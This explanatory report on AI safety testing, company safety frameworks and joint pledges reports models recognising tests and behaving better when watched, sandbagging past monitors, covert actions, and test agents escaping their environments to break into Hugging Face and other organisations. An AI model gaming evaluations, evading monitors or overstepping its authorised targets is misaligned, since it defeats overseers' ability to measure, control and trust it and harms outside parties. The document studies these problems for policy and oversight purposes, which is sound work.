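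A test with many faulty tasks could produce the wrong safety verdict. Suppose a standard holds back any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks, but 30 percent of the tasks are impossible. A model that can do 65 percent of the sound tasks would score 45.5 percent and pass. Other errors barely change the score. When Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers on a web-search test in unintended ways, the correction lowered its score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

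OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, and notes that AI models are now good at finding faults in tests. A safety standard could add a simple check by two people before a hacking task is used. A skilled person would complete the task to prove that it is possible, and another would try to get a passing score without doing the work, to see whether the scoring is too loose. This would be expensive for tasks that take days, but a company has little reason to look for faults in a test that its model has just passed, so somebody has to check the tasks beforehand.

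### Tests that measure something else

A test with no errors can still measure the wrong thing. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles describing these tests gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten tests used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. This was common in tests of "harmlessness" and similar qualities.

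A common worry is that safety tests mostly reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of standard ability tests into one score for each model, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order, and −100 percent would mean that they ranked them in opposite orders. Ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. MT-Bench, a test of how well models satisfy human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with the ability score, so it was no more distinct from ability than another ability test would be.

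Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with models' ability. A company could improve its results on these tests by building a bigger model and advertise the improvement as progress on safety. On tests of knowledge useful for weapons, scores fell as ability rose. The correlation for biological weapons was −87.5 percent, because the researchers counted dangerous knowledge as unsafe and more capable models had more of it. A test on which more capable models score better can still be useful, since a more capable medical model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but passing it gives little evidence about the company's safety work.

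In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked the models very differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. Two companies could therefore each report good results on a different "refusal test", and the order of their models could reverse if they swapped tests.

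Whether two tests agreed often depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. Multiple-choice tests tended to agree with each other, as did tests that used an AI judge. For example, a question in BBQ, a popular multiple-choice bias test, might state that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that it is often the only bias score in a new model's documentation.

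They do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. A word like "bias" may cover several distinct problems, and a good test of one need not agree with a good test of another. Their results suggest that a standard should name the exact test and the exact problem, and use at least two scoring methods for each. Ren and colleagues also want the makers of new safety tests to publish how closely scores on those tests correlate with general ability. Calculating this takes little compute compared with training a model, and the makers can reuse the data that Desai and colleagues released.

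### Training towards the test

Once a company must pass a test to sell a model, its engineers have a strong reason to train the model for that test. If the test covers *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse), engineers will train the model to resist them. This benefits the public unless the model learns to resist only the prompts in the test.

Models can learn a test even if the company didn't intend it. SWE-bench's problems come from public websites, which developers also use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some tasks, all three recalled the original code fixes or exact details of the problem text. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they knew requirements that the description left out.

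Leaks like this make a model look more dangerous on a test of hacking ability, but a company would want it to look less dangerous. The company could train the model to do badly on the test's tasks while keeping it good at similar ones. Testers would struggle to notice this if they used only the published tasks.

The usual remedy is to hold some tests back from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable released model, describes doing this for jailbreaks. AI attackers wrote the prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also tried attackers that adapted over several messages and were quite different from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these too, which is decent evidence that it learned more than the specific prompts it was trained on.

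The evidence is weaker for *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23 percent. But the test used GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used to train the model against such attacks. OpenAI therefore had good reason to bring in an outside firm, Gray Swan, for further tests.

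A standard could require results for both familiar and new attacks. If a model resists 99 percent of the attacks it trained on and 80 percent of new ones, the second figure is a better guide to what criminals will achieve. An outside body would have to write the new attacks, keep them secret and replace them often. Even private tests can be hard to keep secret. For example, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

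### Models that notice the test

Keeping a test secret does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised the standard laboratory procedure and reduced emissions only while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn similar behaviour from training without anyone intending it.

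In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against *covert actions*. These include deliberately hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions by o3 fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent.

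After the training, however, o3's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, also contained more remarks that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) also reports that the same training cut deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent on conversations that resembled real use. OpenAI measured this reduction differently, so the two are not directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why the second was smaller.

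Ordinary training can have the same side effect. In one experimental run meant only to make a model more capable, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent.

Newer models have continued the trend of recognising tests. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic also described "concerning hints" of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.8 but thought they had only modest effects on behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of such recognition in about 29 percent of transcripts from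 its main behavioural tests, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

The problem became serious enough with Astra to undermine an outside assessment. Apollo tested the model before release and found low rates of misbehaviour, but Astra mentioned testing more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, according to the newsletter Transformer. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises similar doubts about OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI stated in a note added to the system card six days after release that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

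A model can look much safer than it is if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 percent. If a later version recognises 99 percent, they will measure 0.1 percent. The later version looks twenty times safer, although it behaves just as badly in real use. It would also have a 74 percent chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure, so adding runs would not solve the problem.

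A model could recognise a test of dangerous ability and do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to try this, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating remarks in its chain of thought. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary text, and in the company's tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

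Testers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI ran Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. A standard could also require companies to report how often a model recognised that it was being tested, and to treat the result as inconclusive if that rate exceeded a set level. Apollo effectively did this with Astra. For this rule to work, companies would have to look for recognition inside the model as well as in its written reasoning, because otherwise they could pass by training the model not to mention the test.

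### How quickly a test goes out of date

Even a good test doesn't stay useful for long. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. Epoch corrected FrontierMath's hardest problems in June 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on them, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

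International standards take much longer. ISO usually needs about three years from the first proposal to publication, and it normally reviews a published standard within five years. AISI and Anthropic recently estimated that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. If that pace continued for three years, the length would grow by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. Models would go from 16-hour tasks now to tasks of about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work.

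| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's figures for models since 2024 | about 5,000 times |
| 4 months | Recent estimates by AISI and Anthropic | 512 times |
| 7 months | METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025 | about 35 times |

The factor of 512 is too uncertain to build a standard on, because small changes in the doubling time lead to very different results, as the table shows. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short, so nobody knows whether the trend has held for the newest models. The figures also come mostly from software work, and a model that can do tasks 512 times as long is not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. Even 35-fold growth, however, would make most of today's tests useless before an ISO committee had finished standardizing them.

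Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare. OpenAI warns readers not to compare most scores across its system cards because it keeps changing the tests and how it scores them. If the test changes with every model, a regulator cannot tell whether models are getting safer. The solution is to run the old and new tests side by side for a while. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it updated some of its tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card.

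### The break-ins of July 2026

Two disclosures in July 2026 cast doubt on the assumption behind all these tests that testing is itself safe. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

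A test before public release, such as the 93-run requirement, could not have prevented any of this, because the models caused the harm while the companies were testing them. A stricter limit would not have helped either, because the companies would still have had to run the test to find out whether a model was above it.

The existing texts only partly covered these events. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how well a company must isolate a test. The EU's Code of Practice came closer to covering them, since it applies to development and sets the five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, but in July the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for these developers.

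California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Most of the bill's definition of these incidents concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and there are no reports that the break-ins caused any. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. A company could reasonably argue that a break-in during a hacking test did not qualify.

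To prevent the break-ins, a standard would have needed to cover the test environment itself. It could require people who did not build the environment to try to reach outside systems from it, and allow the test to start only if they fail. An auditor could check this from their records. But a capable model may find a way out that these people missed, so the standard would also need to require automatic monitoring of outgoing connections and a person with the power to stop the test at once. Because several hundred agents may do things together that one agent would not, the company should test its controls with as many agents as it plans to use.

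OpenAI introduced some controls of this kind only after the break-in. According to its system card, it isolated its training and testing more strictly, encrypted copies of the model, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. Models now also have to pass tests of their behaviour before staff can use them. These rules are sensible, and OpenAI made them binding inside the company by pausing work that did not comply.

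OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards it has in normal use, and Astra in none. Sol's result suggests that such a test might have given a useful warning before July. Astra's result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI developed the model after learning what had gone wrong and Astra often recognises tests.

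### Reports, monitoring and expiry dates

A standard can also require companies to act on what they learn outside tests. Incident reports are the simplest way to start. They should include near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, because these reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. NASA has collected such reports from American aviation since 1976. It removes names and shares the lessons, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies might report more openly under a similar arrangement, although it should not protect a company that ignores the same weakness twice.

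The EU's reporting deadline would have started for OpenAI only when the company discovered its agents' role, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A company with poor monitoring could take much longer to discover its agents' role and still report on time. The standard should therefore also require records and monitoring good enough to trace an attack within, say, two days.

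Monitoring after release can find failures too rare for any test to catch reliably. If a model fails once in a million uses, a test of 299 runs has about a 0.03 percent chance of finding the failure. Ten million real uses would produce about ten failures. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools, and says that this takes significant computing power. But Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, and the developer of an open model cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. Customers may also object to a company reading their work, so the standard would have to specify who may look at a flagged conversation and how long the company may keep it.

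A safety test result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because attackers find new jailbreaks and better tools after its release. To address this, a shared standard could give results an expiry date. A company would then have to repeat the main tests every six months for as long as it offers the model, and sooner if someone publishes an attack that works.

The tests need a separate schedule for replacement. Suppose the hardest task in a test is 16 times as long as anything current models can complete. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, they would catch up after four doublings, or 16 months. The drafters would have to start on a replacement well before then, and the standard could require them to start as soon as any model completes half of the tasks. If the trend slows, the old test stays in use for longer.

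## The safety frameworks companies write for themselves

Most frontier AI companies explain in a safety framework how they will decide what to do about test results. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and many other companies wrote theirs after promising to do so at the Seoul summit.

### From a threshold to a halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the easiest to follow. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each danger has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at Critical can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways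 to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A group of senior safety staff reviews the test results and recommends a classification, and OpenAI's leaders decide. A model classified as High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model classified as Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

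Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds early-warning tests, which raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold so that staff have time to prepare. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a misuse threshold needs a safety case, which an internal committee must accept before general release.

Companies often act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help a beginner build a weapon, but it could not rule this out. It therefore added the stronger protections its framework required at that level, called ASL-3.

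Even a threshold with numbers in it can leave a lot to judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation.

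In Anthropic's example of this doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, which is a ninefold improvement. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic would still have to decide whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and two experts with the same records might well disagree, since extra staff and computing power could also have caused it.

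### One dangerous model at three companies

The three companies describe the danger of biological weapons in similar words but attach different duties to it.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Meaningfully helps a novice with basic relevant training make a known weapon | Helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
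| Duty | Keep up existing filters, access controls and security | Put adequate safeguards in place before release | Get a safety case accepted before general release |
| Higher threshold | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a weapon without human help | None |
| Duty | Extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Have adequate safeguards during development, and halt until OpenAI has specified them | None |

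Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. It would probably cross the lower threshold at all three companies, so each would have to protect it against misuse. But OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm that help would add, which also depends on how many people would try to make the pathogen.

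If a better model could do the work of a world-leading specialist in designing new pathogens, OpenAI would have to stop developing it until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic could continue with protections at least as strong as its current ones, as long as it applied them to more uses and advised governments on detecting the threat. Google DeepMind's duties would stay the same because it has no higher biological threshold.

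Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it promises to do itself. It thinks any developer of such a model would probably need security near the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level should stop most operations by the world's leading state hackers. Anthropic's own plan for the model does not set such a target.

The frameworks differ more on hacking. OpenAI has two thresholds, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's table of thresholds has none. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said its framework had not required this. The decision was probably the most cautious any company had made about a finished model up to then, and nobody could have predicted it from the framework alone.

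### Twelve frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most systematic comparison of what companies' safety frameworks contain. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by March 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 | Naver |
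| Safeguards for released models | 11 | Cohere |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 10 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

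All twelve companies described how they could change their frameworks, but five had no conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. Some gaps have innocent explanations. Cohere, for example, focused on risks to the businesses that use its models, such as insecure code, and may not have expected to build anything that could cause a catastrophe.

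METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strict it was. Microsoft used qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on test scores. A threshold based on scores is easier to check but can still be lenient. For example, in August 2025 xAI set a limit on dishonesty that a model would meet if it lied in fewer than half the cases in a test called MASK.

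The non-profit SaferAI also tried to measure the quality of the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve a lot by learning from each other.

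Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the level of ability at which the company would pause development, or included a systematic search for unknown dangers. These gaps are serious, but the scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged published documents, so a careful company with a short framework would score lower than a careless one with a well-written framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Murray's work on cyberattacks showed that numerical estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so a company might reasonably hesitate to base a public limit on them.

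### How Astra's classification changed its release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

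The new monitoring alone increased the computing power OpenAI needed by about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that saw its framework only as publicity would have had good reason to classify Astra as High and avoid the extra work.

But it is hard to know how much of this to credit to the framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than four weeks before the August announcement, so the company would have faced strong pressure to restrict its next model even without the framework. The framework also made OpenAI decide which safeguards were adequate for a Critical model but did not specify them, and the company had to make that decision when it already had such a model and wanted to sell it.

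On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The framework's three dangers do not include a model overstepping its authority, although the safeguards for High and Critical models should also protect against this. It is unclear whether the framework required the decision. OpenAI's leaders may simply have thought that another break-in would be a disaster for the company.

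### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic had the strictest public promise of any leading developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the promise as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, until version 3.0 of the policy removed it on 24 February 2026.

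Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

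The argument has some force, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that keeps the standard alone gets the worst payoff, and the public may gain little if a reckless rival takes the lead. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for a rival about to overtake it without proper safeguards. Instead it reversed the default, and now promises to follow the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

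According to its public log of policy updates, Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, and it replaced the whole policy two weeks after the decision.

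The new policy has no threshold for entry-level research, but it requires Anthropic to report on the same risk once it relies heavily on models that could plausibly sabotage its work. This may happen before a model would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic had also started writing sabotage reports before the rewrite, without waiting for a model to cross that threshold. So the rewrite did not simply free Anthropic from an inconvenient duty. But a standard is much less useful for restraining a company if the company can rewrite it as a model nears the threshold.

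Smaller changes follow a similar pattern. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published both of these small changes, which is better than breaking a rule quietly, but an outside drafting body would probably have been slower to agree to them.

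The rewrite also improved some things. Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports, which cover all its released models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". These changes give outsiders more evidence. And if a company would have broken its promise to pause as soon as keeping it became expensive, dropping the promise is at least more honest.

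Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause when it thinks it should. The six-week delay Amodei announced for the company's next model shows that Anthropic is willing to use this freedom. But a rival deciding whether to slow down as well would learn little from the policy about how long Anthropic will wait next time.

### Clauses about what rivals do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their safeguards depend on other companies before Anthropic did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt some of its protections only if others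 in the field adopted similar ones, because a single company's efforts would do society little good.

Such clauses could deter a developer from cutting its safeguards, since its rivals might then cut theirs too. But companies mostly can't see each other's safeguards. If one company wrongly suspects another of cheating and relaxes its rules, the others may follow, and the public bears much of the risk. OpenAI's framework requires it to announce an adjustment, which makes a misunderstanding easier to correct.

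Americans for Responsible Innovation has accused all three leading companies of retreating from their earlier promises. The accusation is strongest against Anthropic, whose old and new promises are easy to compare. It is reasonable but less clear against OpenAI. The early OpenAI framework that METR examined covered AI that persuades people on a large scale. OpenAI removed this danger from the framework in April 2025, choosing to address it through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind weakened its framework in one version by making safeguards conditional, then broadened it in the next by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

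### California makes companies keep their word

Until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework, follow it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

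The law requires a framework to explain how the company sets thresholds, tests models against them and chooses safeguards, but it does not set the thresholds itself. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that completes the network attack more than once in 93 runs, and a rival promises "appropriate safeguards for models with advanced cyber abilities". Each then releases a model that completed the attack in 12 of 93 runs, with the same monitoring. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while the second can argue that it kept its promise, although its model is just as dangerous.

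A lawyer at the first company would therefore advise it to write the next version more vaguely. The penalty is small, since $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales. But a public finding that the company broke a safety law could cost it far more in lost contracts and lawsuits, which gives it a stronger incentive to be vague than the fine alone would create.

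An early dispute over the law was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had treated this coding model as High for cyberattacks. The watchdog argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

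OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that wrote an ambiguous rule can usually find a reading that suits it, and the attorney general would have to prove that reading wrong. The dispute might have been settled quickly if the rule had named a test and a score.

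Lawmakers could make vagueness less rewarding by deciding what every framework must contain. *Trust but Verify* notes that New York and Illinois have used California's Senate Bill 53 as a model, so a weakness in it can spread to other states. In November 2026, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California set its own standards for safety, security and transparency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A state standard could require the same core tests and thresholds from every company, so none would gain by promising less than its rivals.

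The panel also recommended shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and allowing officials to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. These changes, which the legislature would have to pass, could let the state act on a danger that the company's own framework had missed. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power.

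### The suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are much older and broader than Senate Bill 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

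Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that nobody has confirmed these self-reported cases as 80 separate cyberattacks.

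OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He has a fair point that the problem is industry-wide, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, but his reply does not address the claim that OpenAI's assurances were false. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the allegations.

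The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. But it could count many more, such as one for every customer who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. A court order requiring this would probably affect the company more than the fines.

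If the state wins only because OpenAI's assurances were misleading, other developers will have another reason to promise less in their frameworks. The nuisance claim is better in this respect because it does not depend on what a company promised. A developer whose agents endanger the public could lose such a case even if its framework never mentioned test environments.

Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. Senate Bill 53 would bind OpenAI to these safeguards more clearly if the company wrote them into its framework.

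## Joint pledges by companies and how far they were kept

A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. Governments have also persuaded developers to make joint pledges, at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House and in Paris in the autumn of 2026. These pledges are closer to a common standard because rivals promise the same things. None of the four carries a penalty of its own, so their record gives a fair idea of what companies do when little more than their reputation is at stake.

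### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The 16 signatories do not include xAI, France's Mistral or any Chinese developer.

The pledge has eight commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call *indicators*.

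| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers and about attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| 3. Security | Protect the parameters (or *weights*) of unreleased models from theft | 3 |
| 4. Outside reports | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 2 |
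| 5. Labelling | Help people recognise sound and images made by AI | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish what models can and cannot do, and how the company tested them | 7 |
| 7. Research | Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
| 8. Public benefit | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 |

The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then consisted of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could therefore keep releasing models that the promises did not cover. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed most of this gap.

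The companies agreed to start at once and continue until regulations covered the same issues, so the pledges had no deadline. The White House also set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies. American law offers an indirect remedy, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers. It accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting settlement. But Facebook had made fairly specific promises about who could see users' data. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize research on societal risks".

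### How eight commitments became 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using wording taken from the pledge. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what the wording describes, and 0 if they did not. The team found these documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and used only those that were public by the end of 2024. It ignored leaks and press reports so that scores depended only on what companies chose to publish.

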